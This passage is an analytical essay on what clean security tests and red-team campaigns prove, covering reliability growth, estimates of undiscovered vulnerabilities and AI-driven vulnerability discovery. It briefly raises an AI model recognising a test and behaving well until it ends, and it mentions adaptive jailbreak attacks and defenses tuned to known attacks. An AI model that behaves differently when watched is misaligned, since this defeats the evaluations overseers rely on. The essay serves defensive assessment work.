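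A more skilled test can change belief far more with fewer attempts. Let q1 be the probability that a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q1) / (1 − q0). In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then divides the odds by nine, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to 10%. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result lowers that probability from 50% only to 40%. If it breaks both equally often, a clean result doesn't change the odds. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a clean result is informative, because the campaign may break acceptable models about as often as unsafe ones.

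The calculation for the file server is a special case. Nobody can exploit a flaw that isn't there, so q0 is zero, while q1 is the chance that the consultants find an existing flaw, which is 1 − exp(−rt). For the folder flaw, q1 is 95% after 60 hours. For the swap, q1 is also zero, so the consultants' test is equally likely to come back clean whether or not the server has the swap.

Kaur suggests measuring q1 by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that AI developers often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The measurement would help, but the real q1 would be lower than the measured one if the model being tested recognizes the test and behaves well until it ends. The known model's weakness is also one that somebody has already thought of, so success against that model is weak evidence that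 the testers would find a weakness that nobody has thought of.

### Attempts that are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's boundary both require independent trials, but the prompts in a benchmark often come in families of near-copies. If a model refuses one prompt in a family, it will probably refuse the rest. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

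A human attacker's attempts are even less independent, because each one depends on how the last one went. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of 100 such attempts as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch. By that count, after 20 clean campaigns, the chance that the next campaign of the same kind will succeed could still be as high as about 14%.

For Kaur, the most important open question about the boundary is whether adaptive attacks could also find rare failures much faster than random sampling does. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that they can, since their search attack usually beat an undefended GPT-5 Mini, on which the stock attack never worked. The boundary of 1.4 in 100,000 is a limit on passive benchmarks, and defenders and attackers who use adaptive methods may both do better.

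Testing teams are not independent of one another. Littlewood and Strigini discuss software that several teams write separately, in the hope that the versions will not fail on the same inputs. The versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Likewise, if two testing teams each have a 5% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that both miss it is 0.25% if their misses are independent, but higher if what makes the flaw hard for one team to find also makes it hard for the other.

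If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, more clean tests can eventually lower the confidence they justify. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider a nuclear power plant's safety system that should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The assessor sees a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated, so that a success tends to follow a success. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this figure rises, peaks and then falls toward zero.

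After a very long clean run, the assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the tests are too easy, or that the program checking them overlooks failures. A system that meets the target but has some faults should eventually fail if the tests are independent and go on long enough. But if the tests all amount to the same test, a much worse system can keep passing them indefinitely. For example, a system that fails once in 1,000 demands would have a 99.9% chance of passing a series of any length.

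Salako and Zhao's result is a worst case that depends on the assessor giving no weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. They report that the decline largely disappears in preliminary work that allows for that possibility. The file-server example also allows for it, which is why the chance of the folder flaw keeps falling there. Even so, a million clean results from one narrow test may deserve less trust than they would if calculated as independent trials.

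Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues point out that attackers also change over time, abandoning methods that fail and inventing others that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. A system under attack therefore doesn't receive the steady mix of inputs that a program in ordinary use may receive from one year to the next. The owner can calculate exp(−rt) for the consultants' 60 hours, but r may jump from zero when someone thinks of the swap.

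### When an easy flaw is evidence about a hard one

The 30% floor in the file-server example depends on the two flaws being independent. If they have a common cause, a clean result can lower the probability of a flaw that the tester could never find.

Suppose the server came from either a careful team or a careless one, with even odds. A careful team leaves the folder flaw 20% of the time and the swap 10% of the time. A careless team leaves them 80% and 50% of the time. Averaged over both teams, the priors are still 50% and 30%. But now 60 hours of clean testing make it more likely that the team was careful, so the probability of the swap falls from 30% to 19%. Unlimited clean testing would lower it to 18%.

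Conversely, if the consultants find the folder flaw, the team was probably careless, and the probability of the swap rises to 42%. Repairing the folder flaw does not lower that probability.

An owner who wants to rely on such a link needs evidence for it beyond the clean test itself, such as a record of many systems in which both kinds of flaw eventually came to light. Preparing for the test can also break the link. A team that knows which attacks the consultants will try can fix only the flaws those attacks exploit. The server then passes because of the preparation, and the result is no longer evidence of careful programming. Similarly, a designer can tune a language-model defense to a fixed list of known attacks without making it any stronger against others.

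If a system has many flaws, ranging gradually from easy to hard to find, the pattern among the easy ones may also predict how many are slightly too hard for the testers to find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of this kind. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so a prompt that seems to fail may still have a small chance, such as 1 in 10,000, of producing a forbidden answer. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance for each prompt in a large set of requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. This measured how close each failed attempt had come to succeeding, whereas an ordinary test records only that it failed.

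They then looked at the most dangerous prompts in samples of different sizes. Larger samples contained worse prompts, and when they converted each chance P to a score, −log(−log P), the highest scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous prompt among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

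In these experiments, a language model instructed to write such requests produced both the small and large samples, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. The forecasts therefore apply to a larger number of similar attempts. Extending a trend from weaker testers to a stronger one also requires assuming that the stronger tester's successes continue the same curve.

Ordinary software gives less reason to expect any curve. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can test a mechanical structure under more stress than it will meet in use, because its behavior changes gradually as the load increases. Software usually lacks this continuity, and its failures come from particular combinations of events. A trap door that opens only for a random 128-bit key is the extreme case. A guess with 127 correct bits fails in the same way as a guess with none, so even a tester who records every attempt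 has no near misses to forecast from.

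## Why long testing still leaves flaws for another attacker to find

The file server in the earlier examples had at most two flaws. A large operating system may ship with many thousands of bugs (programming errors, some of which are vulnerabilities), and its makers spend years finding and fixing them. Engineers use reliability growth models to predict how the failure rate falls as that work continues.

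If testers can find a flaw at all, more testing quickly reduces the chance that they miss it. Increasing testing from 60 to 600 hours cuts the chance of missing the folder flaw from 5% to about one in ten trillion. But for a large system as a whole, the failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is roughly K/t, where the constant K reflects the quality of the code when testing began. Ten times as much testing cuts this rate only to a tenth. Reaching a million hours between failures takes at least a million hours of testing, as with the billion-hour requirement for aircraft.

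### Where K/t comes from

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, briefly derive an upper limit on the failure rate after testing, which they first published in 1996. A flaw that causes r failures per hour survives t hours of testing with probability exp(−rt). If it survives, it still causes r failures per hour, so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is r × exp(−rt). The table gives this contribution for three flaws after 1,000 hours of testing.

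| Average time for the flaw to show itself | Chance that it survives the testing | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 |

A flaw that frequently causes failures adds little to the expected failure rate after testing because the testers have almost certainly removed it, and a very rare one adds little because it seldom causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when a flaw's failure rate r is 1/t, where t is the testing time, and it then equals 1/(et). A system that started with N flaws therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), whatever the individual rates are.

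The limit assumes that later use resembles the tests and that engineers repair each flaw correctly the first time it causes a failure. Repairs often take more than one failure. Edward Adams, who studied bugs in IBM's mainframe software, reported that IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, that delay multiplies the limit by eight.

*Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) addresses why real systems should stay near the upper limit, which the limit alone does not explain. It uses mathematics borrowed from the physics of heat, but part of the argument needs no physics. Suppose a system still fails at rate E after t hours of testing. Because the testers have only removed flaws, it must have failed at least that often all along, so they have removed at least E × t flaws. E × t therefore cannot exceed the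 number of flaws that existed at the start.

Brady and colleagues then argue that E × t stays close to a constant, K, for most of a large system's life. The parts of E × t that shrink quickly soon become negligible, leaving only parts that change so slowly that they are nearly constant. The result holds from when the tests far outnumber the original flaws until they begin to exhaust the possible inputs.

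The formula K/t describes a system with the same number of flaws in each tenfold range of rarity. If K is 100, about 230 flaws each appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, another 230 once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, and so on. Each doubling of the total test time finds about 69 more flaws.

The main evidence comes from Adams's data on faults that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Customers met such faults only because so many of them were running the same software. Brady and colleagues find that Adams's data fit their predicted distribution for the rarer faults but contain fewer frequent faults than it predicts.

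In some systems, the failure rate falls even more slowly than K/t. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

### A million bugs and one attacker

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who co-wrote the K/t proof (not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study), applied this kind of reasoning to a contest between an attacker and a defender. He supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer,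 has the full source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

Paddy would need a billion hours to find one particular bug, but he can use any of the million, so he finds his first after about 1,000 hours, or one year of work. In that year Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's.

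Anderson's original text credits Brian with finding 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found the attacker's, but he would need 100 million hours to reach those figures. Anderson's later textbook chapter, *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), gives 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The next edition's version, *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), gives the defender the full 100 million hours and the attacker 10,000. The attacker finds ten bugs in a year, and the defender has a 10% chance of having found any given one.

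In the original contest, Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy but hardly slows him down. If Microsoft repairs every bug Brian finds in the first year, Paddy's average search lengthens from 1,000 hours to 1,010. Brian would need three billion hours, or 300 years at his present rate, for a 95% chance of having found Paddy's bug. About 50,000 bugs would remain even then, and Paddy could expect to find one in 20 years.

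Anderson considers three ways out for the defender:

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100,000 hours, which he can get by recruiting 100 volunteers or trading discoveries with other groups. Brian's chance of having found the same bug is still 1%. This way out works only if the critical bugs are really few. If there were ten, Paddy's side would need 100 million hours.
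- One repair may remove many bugs. Half of the critical ones might be stack overflows, in which a program writes too much data into a space in memory and overwrites what lies next to it. A new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might stop them all. By 2008 Anderson was writing that the industry had taken many years to nearly fix stack overflows, and that new kinds of flaw kept appearing.
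- The part of the system that enforces security may be small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Schell wanted a security kernel for this reason, and later projects have proved properties of such kernels mathematically. In 2001 Anderson did not expect one in mass-market systems soon, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers away.

The 2020 chapter adds a fourth, which is to watch for attacks and quickly repair whatever they exploit. That limits the damage after somebody has used a flaw, but gives no evidence beforehand that the flaw is absent.

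### How much depends on equal bugs

Paddy and Brian rarely find the same bugs because every bug in the example is equally hard to find and both men search at random. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, both men will tend to find the easy ones, and Brian will usually find them first.

Under the K/t model, if the defender has tested for t hours and the attacker then searches the same way for s hours, the attacker can expect to find about K × s/t new bugs. Paddy has a ten-thousandth of Brian's hours, so he can expect to find K/10,000. If K is 10,000, he finds about one bug in the year, as in Anderson's example. If K is 100, he has only a 1% chance of finding any. Anderson's conclusion that even a modestly equipped attacker can break anything large and complex therefore depends on how many rare flaws real systems contain, which only field data can show.

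Real searches are not random either. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), notes that experienced testers concentrate on recently added code, because most bugs are there. If attackers do the same, the defender will already have found more of the bugs they find than the example suggests. But an attacker can instead concentrate on a dull component that nobody else examines. Anderson cites the Linux software that controls smartcard readers, which volunteers are unlikely to study as closely as an enemy government might.

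### Making every flaw harder to find

Anderson calculated in 2002 that, under the K/t model, making flaws harder to find (for instance, by keeping the source code secret) helps neither the attacker nor the defender if it affects both equally.

Suppose that secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In t hours, testers then find only what they would have found in t/λ hours without secrecy. If the remaining flaws were as easy for an attacker to find as before, the system would fail at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But they are also λ times harder for the attacker to find, which divides the rate by λ and brings it back to K/t.

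If λ is 7, every flaw takes seven times as long to find, so one that used to take ten minutes now takes 70. The testers remove fewer flaws, but after 10,000 hours of testing the system still runs for about as long between failures under the new conditions as it did under the old. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a tool that makes all flaws easier to find. Anderson used the result against both sides of the debate over open-source software, since openness helps the people who repair flaws as well as those who exploit them.

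The two effects cancel only if the testers worked under the same handicap as the attacker. If the testers had the source code and the attacker does not, the attacker's success rate falls to K/(λt). Anderson expected the testers' advantage to fade in large commercial products, because outside users soon do most of the testing. A few dozen employees test with the source code for a year, and then tens of thousands of users try the product without it.

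The cancellation also requires flaws of every degree of rarity. In the example of the million equally hard-to-find bugs, making each one ten times harder to find would lengthen Paddy's search from 1,000 hours to 10,000. Brian would also find fewer bugs, but his discoveries made so little difference that the defense would gain overall.

### Is one bug enough?

Schell's remark that the enemy needs only one hole has become a maxim that defenders have to be perfect because attackers need only one vulnerability. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects that this maxim divides systems into secure and insecure ones. No large system is free of vulnerabilities, so by that standard none is secure and no defensive work short of perfection has any value. Gaynor argues that defenders are winning whenever finding a vulnerability and exploiting it undetected costs the attacker more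 than they would gain.

Several defenses make a successful attack harder without removing any bug. A sandbox can force the attacker to find a second vulnerability after using the first. Monitoring can force the attacker to avoid every mistake, because a single one may expose the intrusion. On the file server, an alarm triggered when a user replaces the same file thousands of times could stop the swap attack even though the flaw remains.

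Anderson's calculation leaves all of this out, since Paddy wins as soon as he finds a bug. But extra layers don't always help much. If Paddy needed a bug in each of three layers, every one as flawed as Windows in the example, and could study copies at home, his search would take 3,000 hours instead of 1,000. Layers help more if he has to attack the live system while it is being monitored. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of detecting him, he would get through all three unnoticed one time in eight.

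Gaynor admits that the economic view can also mislead. A defender who underestimates the attacker may reason carefully and still wrongly conclude that a system is secure enough, and developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass. Gaynor proposes measuring the difficulty with red teams. This brings back the assurance gap, because how hard the protections are for a red team to bypass is evidence of how hard they are for a stronger attacker only if the two would attack in similar ways.

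### A different search instead of a longer one

K/t describes how often a system will fail if people keep using it as the testers did. Brady and colleagues stress that a tester's results are almost no guide to how the system will behave in another environment. In their experience of software development, a testing team soon reaches the point where new bugs are rare, but another tester who takes over the program quickly finds several important ones.

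Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) explain in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that repeating one method gives diminishing returns, because the flaws it missed the first time are mostly the ones it is bad at finding. A different method may be good at finding those flaws.

Suppose a program has equal numbers of two kinds of flaw. Reading the code misses 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second, and fuzzing does the reverse. Used once, either method misses half the flaws. If the defender reads the code twice, 41% of the flaws remain, nearly all of the second kind. A third reading would find only 11% of the remaining flaws, but an attacker who runs the fuzzer once would find 89% of them. Because the second reading found far fewer flaws than the first, the defender would have had reason to think that few were left.

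In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) tried to calculate how far a change of inputs can weaken a test result. He starts with a toy program with two branches. If the tests send 99% of inputs down one branch and later use splits them evenly, the upper limit on the failure rate rises 17-fold, almost entirely because of the branch that was rarely tested.

Bishop then examined a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. In 10,000 test runs with mostly mid-range instrument readings, six of its 140 reachable pieces of code never ran. Switching to mostly extreme readings raised the limit 346-fold. When the tests instead used all readings equally often, the same switch raised the limit by only 21%. He also calculated a limit that holds for any pattern of later use, which for these broader tests was 6.6 times the original.

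A limit of that kind may not cover an attacker whose methods nobody knows, because Bishop assumes that a piece of code fails in proportion to how often it runs. Bishop says this assumption is open to challenge. An attacker can choose the rare values or timing that make well-tested code fail. The file server checks and then opens a file on every request, so the consultants' tests run that code thousands of times, but they never trigger the swap.

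## Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered

The K/t formula needs a value for K, which depends on how many flaws a system has and how rare they are. Testers can't count undiscovered flaws directly, but they can learn something about them from how often two searches find the same flaw and how many things turn up only once in a search.

### Counting fish, then flaws

Suppose a biologist wants to know how many fish live in a lake. She catches 100, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 50, and 10 of them have marks. If marked fish are as easy to catch as the others, about a fifth of the fish in the lake have marks, so there are about 500. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture.

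The same arithmetic can estimate the number of flaws in a program. One team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. The second team has found *m/a* of the flaws the first team found. If those flaws are a fair sample of all *N* flaws in the program, the second team has found about the same share of all *N*. So *b/N* is about *m/a*, and *N* is about *ab/m*. If the teams find 20 and 30 flaws with 10 in common, the estimated total is 60. Together they have found 40 different flaws, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

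*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), a post from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, gives numbers for two automated tools that Google runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript in web pages. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines like V8. BigSleep is a language-model agent that reviews newly added code once a day and writes a test input for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli also picks up new code, usually within a few hours, so the two are fairly comparable.

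The raw counts needed a lot of cleaning. From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. Of these, 95 from BigSleep and 178 from Fuzzilli were labeled as vulnerabilities, but many were duplicates or led to no repair. Capture-recapture works only if someone can recognize the same flaw when it is found again, and in one case the reporting software probably counted a single bug as two because the crashes looked slightly different. After cleaning, BigSleep had 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37, with an overlap of 25%.

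The number of vulnerabilities both tools found depends on what the 25% is a share of. If it is a share of the combined list, the tools found about 66 different vulnerabilities, about 16 of them in common. The estimated total is then about 102, which leaves about 36 undiscovered. If it is a share of one tool's list, the tools had fewer in common and the estimated number undiscovered is higher.

Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Project Zero estimated the overlap at roughly 60%. That figure can't simply replace the 25%, because it comes from a different set of vulnerabilities, all of which somebody had already found. But the table shows how much an overlap of that size would change the estimate.

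| What the overlap is a share of | Undiscovered at 25% overlap | Undiscovered at 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The combined list | 36 | 3 |
| BigSleep's 45 | 77 | 7 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 107 | 15 |

The estimate of 102 is also subject to chance. The two tools found only about 16 vulnerabilities in common, so the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 27 in either direction. Because both tools concentrate on new code, the estimate covers recent changes to V8, not the whole browser.

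### Why the overlap can mislead

The formula assumes that finding a flaw in one search does not change how likely it is to turn up in the other. In real searches, it is sometimes more likely to turn up and sometimes less.

Suppose a program has 200 flaws, half easy to find and half hard. Each of two similar teams finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 90. The teams have about 65 flaws in common, nearly all easy, so the formula estimates that the program has about 125. Together they have found 115 different flaws, so they conclude that about 10 remain, when the true number is 85.

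Now suppose that one team reads the code and the other uses a fuzzer. As in the earlier example, there are equal numbers of two kinds of flaw, and each team finds 90% of the kind it is good at and 10% of the other. Each team finds 100 flaws, but they have only 18 in common, so the formula gives a total of 556. This time the estimate is almost three times the true total of 200, and the teams would expect to find hundreds more flaws when only 18 remain.

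Both problems probably apply to Fuzzilli and BigSleep. Some bugs are easy for any tool to find, which raises the overlap. But Groß concludes that a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two methods, which lowers it. Repairs may lower it further, since one tool can't find a bug that engineers fixed after the other reported it. The estimate of 36 could therefore be too high or too low, even for flaws that these two tools can find.

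### Good-Turing estimation

A second method needs only one search. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised it during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing by treating each input as an insect that an ecologist catches, and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. The method estimates how likely the next input is to take a path that no earlier input has taken.

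The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next individual caught belongs to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of individuals caught. In software testing, the inputs are the individuals and the paths they take through the program are the species. Suppose one of the n inputs, picked at random, had come last. It would have revealed a new path only if no other input took the same path. If f1 paths have appeared exactly once, this is true of f1 of the n inputs, so the chance is f1/n. The next input should be much like the others, so its chance of taking a new path is also about f1/n.

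Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path was about a minute and a half. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

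The fuzzer caused no crashes all week. An input that crashes the program in a new way also counts as a new species, so a new crash can't be more likely than a new species. Böhme therefore treats the Good-Turing figure as an upper limit on the risk that the next input exposes a vulnerability. The rule of three would give a tighter limit on crashes, about 2.4 in 100 million, using only the first day's data. But Good-Turing also estimates how much of the program's behavior the fuzzer has yet to reach, which helps a tester decide whether to continue.

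A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of paths by adding f1²/(2 × f2) to the number already found, where f2 is the number of paths that have appeared exactly twice. After 12 hours, the estimate was about 6,370 paths, of which AFL had found 78%. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen by nearly 1,000 to 5,408. Such estimates therefore take time to stabilize.

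Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found a larger error when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. Pieces of code depend on one another, because an input that enters a rarely used part of a program may run a thousand new pieces. When the hundredth input does this in their invented example, the number of pieces reached by only one input rises from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

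They also tested both methods on four programs with real bugs. Good-Turing overestimated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of more than 100 on one program and more than 3,500 on another. Their own method's estimates were still too high, by factors of about 40 to 350. Overestimates waste testing time but are unlikely to make anyone overconfident.

A fuzzer such as AFL normally adapts by keeping inputs that reached new code and changing them further, so its odds of reaching more new code change as it runs. When this kind of fuzzing was used on eight programs, one existing estimator put the chance of reaching new code at least 100 times too low. A tester who relied on that estimate could stop much too early.

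### The price of the next bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how much more computing power would help. They used more than four years of processor time to run two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. To simulate more machines, they divided the times recorded in these runs by two, four, eight and so on, as if the fuzzers had produced inputs that much faster. This is optimistic, because real machines lose some time coordinating.

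Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines. On 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, the number of extra vulnerabilities found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few cards come quickly and each new one takes longer, a property the K/t model shares.

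In their example, Google is the defender. Suppose it runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

A defender can therefore use its own results to predict roughly how many more vulnerabilities an attacker would find by adding machines, but only if the attacker uses the same kind of tool.

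### How often outsiders find the same flaw

Two tools at the same company may have more in common with each other than a defender has with a real attacker. Studies of rediscovery estimate how many of the vulnerabilities found by one group are later found by someone else. Governments care about this because their spy agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret for their own use, which is riskier if enemies are likely to find the same ones.

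*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the American think tank RAND, examined a private stockpile of 207 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to the software's maker, from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop's account of the study, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and about 40% after 14 years. If outsiders had found a steady 5.7% of the remainder each year, they would have reached about 56% after 14 years. The lower figure of 40% is consistent with some vulnerabilities being much harder to find than others.

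Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied vulnerability reports for products such as Chrome and Android and found much more rediscovery. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, a summary of their study, reports that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days and above 21% within 120 days.

The two studies measured different things. RAND's researchers could see a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a rival spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that people had reported, which may be easier to find than those in a secret stockpile. The two teams acknowledged in their joint Black Hat slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the choice of period also matters.

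A rediscovery rate is the ratio m/a in the capture-recapture formula, so it also gives a rough total. If outsiders found 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, and the stockpile was a fair sample, they found about 5.7% of all such vulnerabilities that year. For each one they found, they missed about 17 others. At a rate of 15% to 20%, they would have missed four to six. Both figures suggest that most vulnerabilities in the software of the time stayed undiscovered from one year to the next.

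### Whether the supply runs down

If testers find and repair flaws faster than programmers add them, reports of new flaws should eventually become rarer. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this effect and could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given piece of software stays constant for long periods.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, responded with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years from May 1998, and searched old versions of the source code to find out when each flaw first appeared. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the code at the start of that period, which is about what one would expect, since 61% of the code in the last version was just as old.

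People did report these old flaws less often over time. By my count, developers learned of 39 of the 87 in the first five of 15 release periods, 33 in the next five and 15 in the last five. But the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the record to 2020 and found that both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable with age.

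Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. Reports can become rarer because few flaws remain or because people have stopped looking.

### The surge of 2026

The people and tools searching for vulnerabilities changed in 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported that databases had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quotes a social media comment projecting that the year's discoveries would add about 26% to the all-time total. This is only one person's projection, but it gives an idea of the scale.

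Much of the increase came from AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover vulnerabilities and which types they find. According to Kovacs's news report on that analysis, *Google* (2026), the vulnerabilities that AI found were more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

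Chrome is a useful case because Google had searched it thoroughly. Böhme and Falk report that Google's fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in it by 2020. Yet Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes a large new round of AI-assisted repairs and a sharp rise in reports from outside researchers. Groß mentions hundreds and sometimes thousands of new bugs and vulnerabilities in programs that fuzzers had already covered well.

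The surge in discoveries is consistent with the earlier studies. Low rediscovery rates had implied that many flaws remained undiscovered, and the new tools seem to have found some of them. Some of the increase also reflects new code and much more searching. But the surge does show that a declining rate of discovery reveals little about what a new kind of searcher can find. People looking for OpenBSD's old flaws found them less often over the period from 1998 to 2005, yet in 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found bugs that had survived for decades in heavily tested software.

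The rediscovery rates are probably out of date. If thousands of people run the same few AI models on the same programs, they will often find the same flaws. A higher overlap would also lower the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose two teams use the same model, find 45 flaws each and have 40 in common. The formula gives a total of about 51, of which they have found 50. They could easily conclude that only one flaw remains, even though the overlap mostly reflects how similar their searches were.

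### Flaws that leave no trace

Every method above starts from flaws, paths or crashes that some searcher has observed. If V8 had 1,000 more flaws that neither Fuzzilli nor BigSleep could find, their lists and the overlap between them would be the same, so the formula would still give 102. Similarly, a fuzzer that never generates a certain kind of input won't record any rare paths that indicate the code such input would reach, however many machines run it.

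Böhme states that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares the rest to insects small enough to pass through a net or species that a light trap doesn't attract. Many fuzzers, for example, never try inputs above a certain size, and most don't vary the operating system or the date.

A fuzzer also needs a way to recognize failures. AddressSanitizer, which Böhme used with AFL, detects errors in how a program uses memory. It would not report an error if the file server sent the payroll to the wrong employee, because the program would be using its memory correctly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such flaws logic bugs, meaning the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A fuzzer could therefore run the faulty code a million times, record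 nothing new and lower its estimate of the remaining risk.

These methods can give a reasonable estimate of how many flaws remain for an attacker who searches as the testers did, although it may be too high or too low. For an attacker with other methods, the estimate is at best a minimum, because it omits every flaw that only the attacker's methods can find. Even that minimum is not certain, since the example of the reader and the fuzzer shows that an estimate can exceed the true total, and only the flaws that searchers have found are certain to have existed.

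A successful search can also raise the estimate of how many flaws remain. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. If a tool like that found the swap in the file server, the owner could fix it but would also learn that the server can contain a kind of flaw that earlier estimates left out.

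## Giving testers source code, time and inside knowledge to offset lesser skill

An owner who can't hire anyone as skilled as the likely attacker can still make the testers' job easier than the attacker's. The company with the file server could give its two consultants the source code, an employee's login and an extra month. A real intruder would have to steal, buy or work out most of this. If the consultants still can't break in, a more skilled outsider without these advantages may fail too.

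### Assume that the enemy knows the design

The idea comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design may take years, and too many people know a design for it to stay secret. For example, every programmer who has worked on the file server's software knows how it checks file names. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes many makeshift defenses for language models that relied on obscurity and were ineffective.

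Secrecy can still slow an attacker down. Anderson calculated under the K/t model that the defender benefits if the testers have the source code and the attacker does not. Kerckhoffs's principle is only that the owner should not depend on secrecy, which is a good reason to show the testers the design.

### What owners hand over

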